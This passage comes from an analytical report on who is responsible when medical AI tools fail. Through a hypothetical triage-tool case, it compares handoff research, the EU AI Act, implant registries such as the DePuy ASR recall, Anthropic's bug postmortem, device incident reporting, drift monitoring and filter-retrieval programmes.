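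Seven of the clinicians the researchers phoned said, without being asked, that following up was somebody else's job. When two people received an alert, each may have assumed the other would act. However, the system sent a second alert only when somebody other than the patient's regular practitioner had ordered the scan, so part of the extra risk may come from care that was already split between several people.

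When the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, the odds of neglect were much lower (odds ratio 0.12). A conversation lets the receiver ask questions and say who will act. But Singh and colleagues point out that radiologists probably phoned only about emergencies, which clinicians would have treated quickly anyway, so the effect of the call itself is likely smaller. The researchers also contacted clinicians directly and urged them to act on the neglected results, but a week later the clinicians had done so in only half of the 92 cases.

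Clinicians may not agree on whose job it is to tell the patient about an abnormal result. Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening Test*, surveyed 275 practitioners in three New England networks. For an abnormal mammogram, 71% said the clinician who interprets the image usually notifies the patient. For an abnormal lung scan, 8% said so, and 76% named the primary care practitioner. Respondents could name more than one person. When asked who manages the follow-up of a mammogram, 64% named the primary care practitioner and 48% named the clinician who interprets it, so more than one in ten must have named both.

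Practitioners were also more satisfied with the process for breast cancer than for the other cancers. Atlas and colleagues suggest that legislation on mammograms may be one reason follow-up works better there. If so, it helps to have a rule that settles, before a result arrives, who must act on it. But the survey measured practitioners' beliefs, not patient outcomes, and only 57% of those invited took part.

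Even a message to one person can fail if that person is away or has left. Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, examined 88 investigations of late diagnoses in the US veterans' health service in which software had played a part. In one, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody was covering. In another, scan results went to a trainee who had already left. In a third, both the primary care practitioner and a specialist received a biopsy result, and neither took appropriate action. In cases with enough detail to calculate the delay, it was typically six months.

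Eighteen of the investigations found inadequate cover for absent staff, and 11 found that it was unclear who should follow up. These figures do not measure how common such failures are, because they come only from delays that somebody noticed and chose to investigate. A hospital can remedy these failures fairly easily by sending warnings about its triage tool to a role, such as the nurse in charge of quality, and naming a deputy for when that nurse is away.

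### What developers tell deployers

In Europe, the law specifies much of the information that a developer must hand over. Article 13 of the AI Act lists what the instructions for a high-risk system must contain, including:

- the system's purpose and how accurate it was in tests;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could create a risk;
- how people should oversee the system;
- the maintenance it needs, including software updates;
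- any changes that the developer planned when it first assessed the system.

This roughly matches the first four parts of I-PASS. A hospital that received such instructions would know far more than one that had only seen a sales presentation, but it might still not learn of the interpreter fault. The Act requires results for particular groups of patients only "when appropriate", and a firm that had never thought about interpreters would have no such results to report.

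The hospital has some of the missing information. The software firm cannot know that 4% of the seriously ill patients there speak through an interpreter, or that nurses write shorter notes for them, unless somebody tells it. In a handoff between doctors, the receiver mostly listens, but a hospital taking over an AI tool also has to tell the firm about the setting where the tool will be used.

The Act has no equivalent of the fifth part. Neither Article 13 nor Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, requires anyone at the hospital to confirm they have understood the instructions. A signature on delivery would not be enough, just as opening an alert in Houston did not mean anyone acted on it. The developer would need to hear hospital staff explain, in their own words, what the tool cannot do and who will watch for problems.

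The software firm also receives a handoff from the model company in the form of documentation, which Article 53 requires the model company to keep up to date. Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. It does not explicitly require this to include advance notice of every change.

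Information passes from the model company to the software firm, then to the hospital's project team, and finally to the department where a nurse uses the tool. If each of the three handoffs passed on 90% of the important warnings, only 73% would reach the people who use the tool. The last handoff happens inside the hospital, and the developer may not know whether it took place.

### When an update reopens the handoff

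A doctor who takes over a patient expects the patient's condition to change and watches for it, but a department that takes over software may expect it to stay the same. Some of the delays that Powell and colleagues examined began when software changed and stopped sending reminders that staff relied on, and staff did not notice. One software upgrade lost patients' recall appointments. Elsewhere, radiologists used codes that were no longer active, so the system did not notify anybody of the results.

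A model change in month four could affect the triage tool in the same way, and the hospital accepted responsibility only for the version it had watched for 30 days. It seems fair for the firm to remain responsible for an update until the hospital confirms that it knows about the change and has seen new test results. The same rule could apply between the model company and the firm.

Software firms could reasonably object that a security fix cannot wait for 100 hospitals to reply. They could install urgent fixes at once, tell the hospitals the same day, and remain responsible for the effects until each hospital has replied. Less urgent changes can wait for the replies.

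Sending too many notices is also a risk. One clinician in the veterans' health service, covering for a colleague, received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. A hospital with 50 AI tools might get several update notices a week, most of them about trivial changes. I-PASS starts with illness severity for a similar reason, and staff in Atlanta wanted written handoffs only for patients who needed watching or follow-up. Developers could likewise ask for a reply only about changes that might alter a patient's score.

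The wording of a notice matters too. In another of the veterans' cases, an emergency clinician recorded an abnormal scan in the middle of a long note, and the primary care practitioner read the note but missed the finding. A sentence about "improved handling of brief inputs" on the third page of a list of changes would be just as easy to miss. A hospital would be more likely to react to a message that scores may change for patients with short notes.

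Rescoring old notes can reveal an unannounced change and show whether an update has done harm. At the start of month four, the hospital has three months of records, including about 60 seriously ill patients who used an interpreter. Suppose the original version scored 6 of them too low. If the model company's change caused the fault, the new version would score about 18 of the same patients too low. The hospital could find this difference in days, and it is large enough to justify stopping the update.

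### A handoff record for the triage tool

The table below shows how a hospital and a software firm could adapt I-PASS for the triage tool. The details are invented, and no hospital is known to use this form.

| Part of I-PASS | Entry for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Watcher. A score that is too low can delay emergency treatment. |
| Patient summary | Version 2.1, running on the model company's March release. The firm tested it at three other hospitals, where it missed 10% of seriously ill patients. It has no separate results for patients who use interpreters. |
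| Action list | The quality nurse compares missed cases by language every month. The firm retests the tool on stored notes before any change that could affect scores. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the miss rate for any group doubles, nurses score that group by hand. If the quality nurse is away, the deputy head of nursing takes over her tasks. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The head of the emergency department explains the tool's limits and lists the tasks her staff accept. The firm and the project team correct any mistakes. All three sign and date the record. |

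The responsibility matrix described earlier gives each task an owner. This record adds evidence that the owner knows about the task and has agreed to do it. The record applies to only one version of the tool, so after an update that could change scores, the parties have to go through the affected parts again.

The conversation at the end might have exposed the interpreter problem before go-live. A department head who had to explain the tool's limits aloud would reach the sentence about interpreters and might well ask what results to expect for those patients. The firm would have to admit it did not know, and the hospital could then check that group separately from the first month. But she could also read the sentence aloud and move on, especially if she was the fifth person that week to sign a form.

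I-PASS reduced errors among doctors who handed over patients every day and had several hours of training. A hospital might hand over an AI tool only a few times a year, so staff would get little practice, and there is no reason to expect the same 23% drop in errors. The record would also take far longer than 2.5 minutes. A hospital could reasonably reserve the full record for tools that affect treatment and use a shorter one for software that books meeting rooms.

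Hospital lawyers may worry that if the hospital signs the handoff record, the software firm could later argue that the hospital knew about the missing test results and accepted the risk. The record should therefore list the responsibilities the firm keeps as well as those the hospital takes on. The hospital can accept the duty to compare patients by language, but it cannot sensibly accept responsibility for a model change it does not know about. A record that states this division accurately makes it harder for the firm to avoid responsibility than a general statement that the customer is responsible for safe use.

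A signed record also preserves facts that people forget. If a nurse finds the fault in month seven, the hospital can look up which version was running in each month, what the firm had tested and who had agreed to watch for problems.

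## Whether a late failure can be traced to its cause

A signed handoff record can show which version of the triage tool was running in month four, but not whether that version injured anybody. To find out, somebody has to decide how long to keep counting bad outcomes and then work out which ones the tool caused, as surgeons have had to do for operations and implant makers for their devices.

### When complications appear

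The American College of Surgeons runs a database in which trained reviewers record what happens to patients for 30 days after an operation. Lavallée, Schramm and colleagues (2014), in *Peri-Operative Morbidity Associated with Radical Cystectomy in a Multicenter Database*, used it to study 2,303 people who had their bladders removed. The typical patient went home after eight days, and only 15.6% of complications occurred after discharge. A hospital might conclude that it would miss little if it stopped counting complications at discharge.

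That figure includes blood transfusions, by far the most common complication, which the database counts only if they happen during surgery or in the next 72 hours. Among patients who had any other complication, at least 29% had one after going home. The share also varies widely by complication. Patients were already at home for 58.8% of urinary infections and half of deaths, but only 5.6% of heart attacks.

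Jeong, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of 30-Day Postdischarge Morbidity and Readmission after Radical Gastrectomy*, found a similar mix at a South Korean hospital that asked stomach-cancer patients to return two weeks and one month after discharge. Of all complications among 2,107 patients, 16.6% appeared after discharge, on average 9.5 days later. For narrowing where the surgeon had rejoined the gut, the share was 83.3%. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospitals' rankings changed substantially when the counts included complications after discharge, so the cutoff date can affect which hospital looks worse.

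It is harder to tell whether 30 days is long enough from a database that stops at day 30, but the timing of the recorded cases gives a clue. *NSQIP data collection up to 30 postoperative days is sufficient* (Hopper, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) examined 271,397 orthopaedic operations from 2019.

| Complication | Average day | Median day |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 5.8 | 3 |
| Stroke | 8.1 | 4 |
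| Pneumonia | 8.0 | 5 |
| Urinary infection | 12.4 | 11 |
| First unplanned reoperation | 15.1 | 15 |
| Deep wound infection | 16.2 | 17 |
| Wound reopening | 17.7 | 18 |

If a complication were equally likely on every day of the month, half of the cases would happen by about day 15. Half of the heart attacks happened by day 3, so few of those connected with the operation probably come after day 30. Wounds were more likely to reopen in the second half of the month than in the first, and there is no reason to think they stop reopening on day 31. Hopper and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from the shape of each distribution. They also note that the database does not track some of the slowest failures, such as an implant that works loose.

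Jonker, Lahr and colleagues (2021), in *Post-discharge Telemonitoring of Physical Activity, Vital Signs, and Patient-Reported Symptoms*, followed 58 older cancer patients in the Netherlands for 90 days after surgery. At home, 24 of them had a complication, which began within two weeks of discharge for 17 patients and after more than 30 days for 4. The group is small, but the results suggest that a month of monitoring can be too short even when most problems appear early.

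### How long to keep counting

Suppose that an AI tool's failures surface at random, with an average delay of 45 days. "At random" here means that a failure still hidden on any given day has the same chance of surfacing the next day, however long it has been hidden. The share that surfaces within *t* days is then:

*1 − e^(−t/45)*

where *e* is about 2.718. A 30-day window catches 49% of the failures and a 90-day window 86%. To catch 95%, the hospital would have to keep counting for 135 days. If the average delay were 200 days instead, 30 days would catch only 14% and 90 days 36%.

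A hospital that stops looking for failures at day 30 will also underestimate how long they take to surface. The failures it did catch would have surfaced after about 13 days on average, so 30 days would seem more than long enough.

Counting for longer also picks up more injuries that the tool didn't cause. Suppose the tool causes 20 injuries in all, with the same 45-day average delay, and 10 similar injuries would happen every 30 days without it.

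| Window | Injuries the tool caused | Unrelated injuries | Share the tool caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.7 | 10 | 49% |
| 90 days | 17.3 | 30 | 37% |
| 365 days | 20.0 | 122 | 14% |

A developer that had to pay for every injury within a year would pay for 142 injuries when it had caused only 20. With a 30-day window, it would pay for 10 of the injuries it caused and 10 that it did not cause.

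A comparison group helps with this. If similar hospitals without the tool record 30 such injuries in 90 days, the tool probably accounts for the other 17. But nobody can tell from these totals which 17 of the 47 patients were injured because of the tool. Civil courts in Britain and the US generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. A patient picked at random from the 47 would not meet that standard, because the chance that the tool caused their injury is only about 17 in 47.

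The interpreter patients would be in a stronger position. By the end of month seven the tool had missed 42 of them, when 14 would have been normal. On average, two of every three missed patients would have got a correct score from a tool that treated everyone alike. A patient would still have to show that the wait made their condition worse, and judges differ on how much weight to give group statistics.

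Deciding when the window should start is also harder for software. An operation happens once, but a developer can change a tool many times, so the hospital would do better to start a new window after every update that could affect scores.

### The ASR hip

Surgeons have replaced worn hips with a metal ball in a plastic socket since the late 1950s. These implants looked good after five and ten years, but after about 15 the plastic tended to break up and inflame the tissue around it, according to *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*. Younger patients could expect to outlive their implants, so manufacturers returned to an older design, a metal ball in a metal socket.

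In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched a metal-on-metal hip implant called the ASR, sold as a full replacement and as a "resurfacing" version that preserved more of the patient's bone. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014), in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, explain that European rules let the company sell both on the grounds that they resembled an implant already on the market. By August 2010 about 93,000 people had received one, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

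Some of these hips shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to operate again to replace the hips. Some hips of every brand need this second operation, called a revision. Guidelines in England allowed up to 10% of hips to need revision within ten years, or roughly 1% a year. Of the ASR resurfacing hips, 7.5% had needed revision after three years.

A single surgeon could hardly have noticed that the ASR hip was failing too often. A surgeon who had implanted 20 would expect 1.5 revisions after three years, when 0.6 would be acceptable, and more than half of such surgeons would have seen one revision or none. Even a large hospital had few cases to go on. *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement* (Fernández-Valencia, Gallart and colleagues, 2014) reports eight revisions among the patients who had received 83 ASR sockets in Barcelona.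 Among 1,000 patients, though, there would be 75 revisions after three years, when 30 would be acceptable.

National registries had those numbers because they recorded the brand of each hip and any later revision. The pattern came out in stages:

- In 2007 Australia's registry reported that surgeons were revising unusually many ASR hips. It did so again in 2008, when British researchers also raised the problem at conferences and in journals.
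- In 2009 the registry for England and Wales published the 7.5% figure. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia at the end of that year.
- In April 2010 the UK regulator warned about metal-on-metal hips in general, without singling out the ASR.
- In August 2010 DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide.

The Australian registry could also compare the ASR with competing implants. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that after five years, surgeons had revised 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips and 4% of all other resurfacing hips. This comparison makes many other explanations for the failures less likely. For example, patients who get a resurfacing hip are often young and active, which wears out any implant, but that is true of patients with the other brands too.

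DePuy first responded by advising surgeons to change their technique. Poor technique was a plausible cause, since a socket at the wrong angle can wear faster. But it could explain the registry's figures on its own only if surgeons were much worse at fitting this brand than the others. The sockets in Barcelona were all at a correct angle, including those in patients who needed a revision. And an implant that fails unless the surgeon positions it more exactly than a rival's arguably has a design fault.

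By then, researchers had proposed that a specific defect made the metal wear quickly. Wienroth and colleagues report that studies DePuy itself commissioned between 2005 and 2011 had also warned of engineering problems. The company has never accepted that the hip was defective. In 2013 its parent offered about 8,000 people in the US a settlement estimated at $2.47 billion, and in 2016 an Australian court approved another for AU$250 million.

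The registries therefore made it possible to trace the failures to one product, but they did not make anyone act quickly. Three years passed between the first Australian report and the worldwide recall. Members of the British registry's committee have written that the registry was not confident there was a problem until it had analysed the data for 2008, and it did not report the ASR to the regulator until April 2010. Wienroth and colleagues think the regulator could have called for a halt in 2009.

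Registries seem to be worth the money. In *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?*, Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) estimate that Australia's registry cost AU$42 million over 23 years and produced benefits worth ten times as much. Most of the benefit came from fewer repeat operations in general, and only AU$24 million came from recalls. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened in Australia without a registry, and one of the authors works for the registry.

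### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

The ASR did not change once it was inside a patient, but AI companies may alter a system several times in a month. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults.

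The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too, so one person could get a series of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

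A second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a change made at about the same time and could make a model overlook the most likely next word. Each fault affected a different set of models.

The third shows how hard it can be to name a single cause. In December 2024 engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a different bug in the compiler, the program that translates the code to run on Google's chips. The bug had been there all along, but the workaround had happened to hide it. The failure would not have happened without both the bug and the rewrite.

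The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not look at the answers people were complaining about. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers, which had seemed routine.

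Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because descriptions of specific changes had helped it tell the faults apart. All this is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check most of it. But the account is unflattering and includes dates and shares of traffic that few developers publish.

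The company took about six weeks to find the first fault and finish correcting it on its own platforms, even though it controlled the models, the servers and the record of changes. In the triage case, the model company and the software firm split that control, and only the hospital knows what happened to the patients. The chance of noticing a fault also depends on where the customer rents the model. On Amazon's cloud service, the first fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a hospital using the model there would have had almost no chance of noticing it from its own results.

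### Disputed reports about a surgical device

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning to the software in 2021. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were hurt between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were.

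Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, are suing. One suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. The other alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and ignored a surgeon's warning. Reuters could not verify these claims.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury.

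Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but Reuters does not give the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Reports can also increase because doctors hear about a problem and start looking for it, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon was using the device in both stroke cases, so those two cases alone are not enough to separate the effect of the software from other features of his operations.

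Integra's argument also has a weakness, because a lack of evidence means little if nobody has collected the evidence that would settle the question. The machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots a path between two points. Investigators would need to know whether it was in use during each operation, what it displayed and where the instrument actually was. They could then compare injuries per 1,000 operations with and without the AI features. Some of the surgeon's records exist, but a court order keeps them confidential.

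### What incident reports can prove

The reports about TruDi come from MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. The law requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain events to it, but not individual doctors or patients. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes how little the database reveals about AI. One analysis of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 found that 98% concerned just five products. Most of the reports described the problem only as a "malfunction".

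Manufacturers submit almost 97% of all reports in the database, so the company with the most to lose often writes the first account of what happened. Its account may well be right. Tuoi Tre News mentions 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way data appeared on screen but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each, so nobody outside the company can confirm the count.

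Reports can also arrive late. Price writes that almost a third miss the deadline, most of them by more than six months. By then a developer may have replaced the version that failed.

Even a complete database of this kind, with every report filed on time, would probably have missed the interpreter fault, because it collects only events that somebody has recognised as a device problem. Each patient who needed an interpreter waited too long, which happens in every emergency department, and the software did nothing a nurse would call a malfunction. Price points out that a tool that works worse for one group of patients does not fit the usual reporting categories.

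Incident reports can still show that a certain kind of failure is possible, which may be enough to start an investigation. Ten detailed reports of the same error in the same version would be a strong lead. But incident reports, like a count of customer complaints, cannot show how often the failure happens or which product is safer. The hip registries could show both because they included patients whose implants had not failed.

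### Separating a decline from its cause

A hospital with good outcome data can treat the search for a fault as a series of statistical questions. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose two kinds of test. One asks whether the data has changed since release, for example because patients are older or nurses write shorter notes. The other asks whether the model has become worse by more than some tolerable amount. If *M₀* is its performance at release, *M₁* its performance now and *τ* the tolerable drop, the hospital looks for convincing evidence that:

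*M₀ − M₁ > τ*

The questions need separate tests because either change can happen without the other. Nurses might start abbreviating common words without affecting the scores. Or a new treatment might change which patients are in danger while the notes stay the same.

Suppose the interpreter fault began with the model company's update. The tool caught 54 of 60 seriously ill interpreter patients (90%) in the first three months and 42 of 60 (70%) in three later months. If the hospital tolerates a drop of 5 percentage points, chance would not easily explain a drop of 20. But among all seriously ill patients, the share caught fell only from 90% to 89.2%, well within the limit. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide a decline in one group, and would search for the affected patients after a positive result.

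Dolin and colleagues' scheme tests performance only after it finds a change in the data. If a hospital rents its model, the scheme can miss a failure, because an update can make the model worse while the data stays the same. The hospital should therefore test performance on a schedule, whether or not the notes have changed. Such tests need clinicians' judgements, which are scarce, and Dolin and colleagues regard this scarcity as one of the main unsolved problems. They leave the question of why performance fell largely to future research.

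*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for that step. It divides a decline among several changes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. The method deals with changes in the data while the model stays fixed, but the same arithmetic can include a model update. Suppose nurses began writing shorter notes for interpreter patients at about the time the model changed, and the software firm can test every combination of the two changes. The table shows the share of seriously ill interpreter patients the tool would miss.

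| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length notes | 10% | 12% |
| Short notes | 14% | 30% |

Misses rose by 20 percentage points in all. If the notes changed first, they would add 4 points and the update would add 16. If the update came first, it would add 2 points and the notes 18. The Shapley value averages each change's contribution over both orders, which attributes 11 points to the notes and 9 to the update.

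Of the 20-point rise, 14 points appear only when both changes are present. The method splits those 14 points equally by convention, not because of evidence about the fault, so a court could reasonably divide the blame differently. Even if short notes account for 11 points, that does not show that the nurses did anything wrong or that the hospital should pay 55% of the damages.

Although a software firm can rerun an old model, nobody can rerun the past with different patients, so Zhang and colleagues account for changes in the data by giving more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. If short notes made up 10% of the old records and 60% of the new, each old short note would count six times. This method fails if the old records contain no short notes.

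The method also requires someone to know beforehand what influences what, because the data alone may not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts an outcome *Y* by multiplying a measurement *X* by a fixed number *φ*. In one case *Y* influences *X*, as an infection causes a fever, and the average of *Y* moves from *μ₁* to *μ₂*. In the other, *X* influences *Y*, as smoking causes lung disease, and it is the average of *X* that moves. The model's average squared error changes by the same amount in both:

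*(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)*

The change to blame is *Y* in the first case and *X* in the second, but the two cases can't be distinguished by the size of the decline. At the hospital, somebody who knows how nurses work with interpreters would have to say which case applies. The method also assumes that the records include every relevant factor, so it can't identify interpreter use as a factor if the hospital doesn't record who used an interpreter.

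### Which records a hospital would need

For the triage tool, simpler comparisons might be enough, because the three suspected causes would leave different traces.

| Suspected cause | When the gap appears | Where it appears | What happens when the firm rescores old notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off chosen using other hospitals' patients | From the first day | At most hospitals with similar patients | Old and new versions miss the same patients |
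| Model company's change | In month four | At every hospital that got the change, at about the same time | New version misses more patients than the old one |
| Shorter notes | When nurses' habits changed | At this hospital, or others with the same habits | Both versions give higher scores if somebody fills in the missing details |

To use the second column, the hospital needs a dated record of every version, including the model underneath the software firm's product. It also needs outcomes from before the fault appeared, broken down by whether the patient used an interpreter. The third column depends on pooled reports from other hospitals, which usually only the software firm can collect. To repeat the test for the last column, somebody must have kept the original notes and scores, and the model company must still be able to run the old model.

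The hospital should also compare patients who use an interpreter with everyone else over the same months. Suppose the tool's miss rate rose from 10% to 30% for interpreter patients and from 10% to 12% for the others, perhaps because a winter flu outbreak made patients harder to assess. The update or the notes would then explain about 18 points of the 20-point rise among interpreter patients. This assumes that flu raised the miss rate equally in both groups, which the hospital could check against earlier winters.

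The causes may also overlap, as they did at Anthropic. A cut-off that was slightly wrong from the start might have done little harm until the model changed. The gap would then be small at first and jump in month four, and each company could point to the other's part in it.

How much certainty the parties need depends on what they want to do. Trouble that starts soon after a change may be reason enough to reverse it. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but still reversed the change for that model. Dividing a $1 million loss among three organisations takes much stronger evidence. DePuy was still contesting the cause in court years after it recalled the hip. If the hospital and the two companies wait for that standard of proof before correcting the triage tool, it will keep giving low scores to patients who use interpreters.

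## Whether one named owner repairs failures better

The parties can start repairing the triage tool before they agree on what caused the fault, but somebody has to take charge of the work. Supporters of a single named owner expect that person to act sooner than several parties who share the job. Clinicians neglected abnormal scans more often when two of them got the alert, which supports this view. Medical researchers have also studied the question in patients who need a repair after surgery and in patients with a device that a doctor was supposed to remove later.

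### Going back to the hospital that operated

A patient who develops a complication at home after surgery can return to the hospital that operated or go to a different one. The first hospital has the records and often the surgeon, so it ought to be better at treating the complication.

Brooke, Goodney and colleagues (2015), in *Readmission destination and risk of mortality after major surgery*, tested this with billing records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They followed about 1.1 million patients who were readmitted within 30 days of discharge after one of 12 operations. Between 66% and 83% returned to the hospital where they had surgery, depending on the procedure. After general surgery, such as the removal of part of the bowel, 15.6% of patients readmitted to the original hospital died within 90 days, compared with 18.7% of those readmitted elsewhere.

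The two groups differed in other ways, though. Someone who collapses at home goes to the nearest emergency department, while someone with a milder problem can travel back to the hospital that operated. After operations on blood vessels, 86% of readmissions to a different hospital were urgent, compared with 78% of readmissions to the original one.

To address this, Brooke and colleagues first adjusted for 74 recorded characteristics and found that patients who returned had 26% lower odds of dying. But billing records don't show exactly how ill somebody was on arrival, so they also used an instrumental variable analysis. It compared hospitals whose patients usually came back with hospitals in the same region whose patients often went elsewhere, since one patient's condition has little effect on what a hospital's other patients do. The odds of death were 8% lower at the hospitals with more returns.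 The paper reports the difference as significant for six of the 12 operations, although only four of the printed ranges clearly exclude no effect.

The 8% probably understates the benefit of returning, because some patients in both groups did the opposite of what was usual at their hospital. But it could overstate the benefit if hospitals that get their patients back are better in other ways.

Knowledge of the original operation seems to explain part of the advantage of returning. Death rates were lowest when the same surgeon was involved both times, and the advantage was larger for surgical complications than for medical ones such as heart failure. But among coronary bypass patients who lived at least 50 miles away, those who returned had slightly higher odds of dying.

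Shawon, Lujic and colleagues (2024), in *Readmission destination following cardiac surgery and its association with mortality outcomes*, found no clear advantage to returning to the operating hospital in New South Wales, Australia. Only 28% of 14,708 heart-surgery patients with an emergency readmission did so. The odds of death within 30 days were 3% higher for those who went elsewhere, but the true difference could plausibly be from 25% lower to 41% higher. That range includes the roughly 15% increase that Brooke and colleagues' first method implies for bypass patients, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Shawon and colleagues suggest that Australian hospitals may coordinate better, partly because many surgeons work at both public and private ones. *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay* reports that US patients readmitted to a different hospital in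 2018 and 2019 had 18–20% higher odds of dying there, which is similar to the older US figures.

In the triage case, the software firm is in the position of the original surgeon. Its knowledge would help most if the fault lies in its own work, such as the cut-off. If short notes are the cause, the hospital can do much of the repair itself, as long as the firm explains how the tool handles them.

### Filters that nobody removed

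A vena cava filter is a small metal device that catches blood clots before they reach the lungs. Doctors place it in the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart, usually because the patient cannot safely take blood thinners. Most patients need it only for a while, and it does the most good if a doctor removes it within 90 days. A filter that stays in can break, move or pierce the vein.

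The doctor who places an inferior vena cava filter may never see the patient again, and the doctor who ordered it often loses touch too. In 2010 and 2014 the FDA advised that both should be responsible for following the patient and having the filter removed. National estimates still put removal at 12–18%. *Inferior Vena Cava Filter Retrieval Trends* (Ionescu, Anusim and colleagues, 2021) reports that at one Michigan institution, 21% of retrievable filters from 2015 to 2018 were removed within a year.

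Several hospitals have tried to do better:

| Hospital | What it did | Removed before | Removed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Sent one letter to each patient and their doctor | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Colorado | Made the team that placed the filter responsible, instead of sharing the decision | 49% | 61% |
| New Orleans | Booked a clinic visit when placing the filter and phoned patients who missed it | 33% | 52% |
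| Pennsylvania | Had one physician assistant track every filter | No comparison | 93% |

The Kentucky hospital told people about the task but did not assign it to anyone. *Non-retrieval of inferior vena cava filters as a patient safety concern* (Brown, Talbert and colleagues, 2018) describes letters that asked the patient or doctor to contact the clinic. The letters seem to have had some effect, because the 8.1% removal rate came after about nine months and the 4.4% rate after more than two years. But each rate is based on only seven removals, and more than 90% of the filters stayed in.

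The closest test of one owner against two comes from Colorado. *Inferior Vena Cava Filter Retrieval Rates Associated With Passive and Active Surveillance* (Sterbis, Lindquist and colleagues, 2023) compared 386 patients from before a change in 2016 with 313 from after it. Before the change, the team that placed the filters kept a register and sent reminders, but the patient's other doctors had to decide on removal. Afterwards, the team contacted those doctors about once a month and could decide on removal itself.

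Under the new arrangement, the hospital lost touch with more patients, 14.7% compared with 9.1% before. But doctors declared far fewer filters permanent, 1.6% compared with 12.2%. Some of the earlier decisions to declare filters permanent may have been right, but Sterbis and colleagues could not judge that from the records.

More patients in the earlier group had also died within 90 days (17.4% versus 10.5%), which left less time to remove their filters. If none of those patients had their filters removed before they died, the removal rates among everyone else were about 60% and 69%, which narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to 9. The hospital had also switched to different brands of filter. A filter was still more likely to stay in under the shared arrangement after Sterbis and colleagues excluded the early deaths and adjusted for age, cancer and other factors. Because the team gained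 the responsibility and the power to decide at the same time, nobody can say how much either would have achieved alone.

*Establishment of an inferior vena cava filter retrieval program* (2025) reports that filter removal in New Orleans rose from 37.5% to 61.3% among patients without major injuries. The rate barely changed among trauma patients, from 25% to 26%, though there were only 39 of them. Trauma patients often miss appointments, and an owner who relies on appointments can do little about that. The paper suggests removing some filters before patients go home, since half of the trauma patients stayed in the hospital for more than three weeks.

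By contrast, *A review of inferior vena cava filters* cites a study in which doctors removed 55% of filters from trauma patients whom a nurse followed up, compared with 19% from those with no recorded follow-up. However, patients who keep in touch with a nurse are probably also easier to bring back for a procedure.

The Pennsylvania programme's 93% removal rate looks by far the best mainly because of how the programme counts. Matsumoto, Cun and colleagues (2025), in *Managing an effective system for retrieving IVC filters*, followed 607 filters placed between 2012 and 2023. Doctors removed 260, patients died with 253 still in place, and doctors decided that 75 should stay. The 93% excludes those last two groups. As a share of all 607 filters, the removal rate was 43%, lower than Colorado's rate under shared responsibility.

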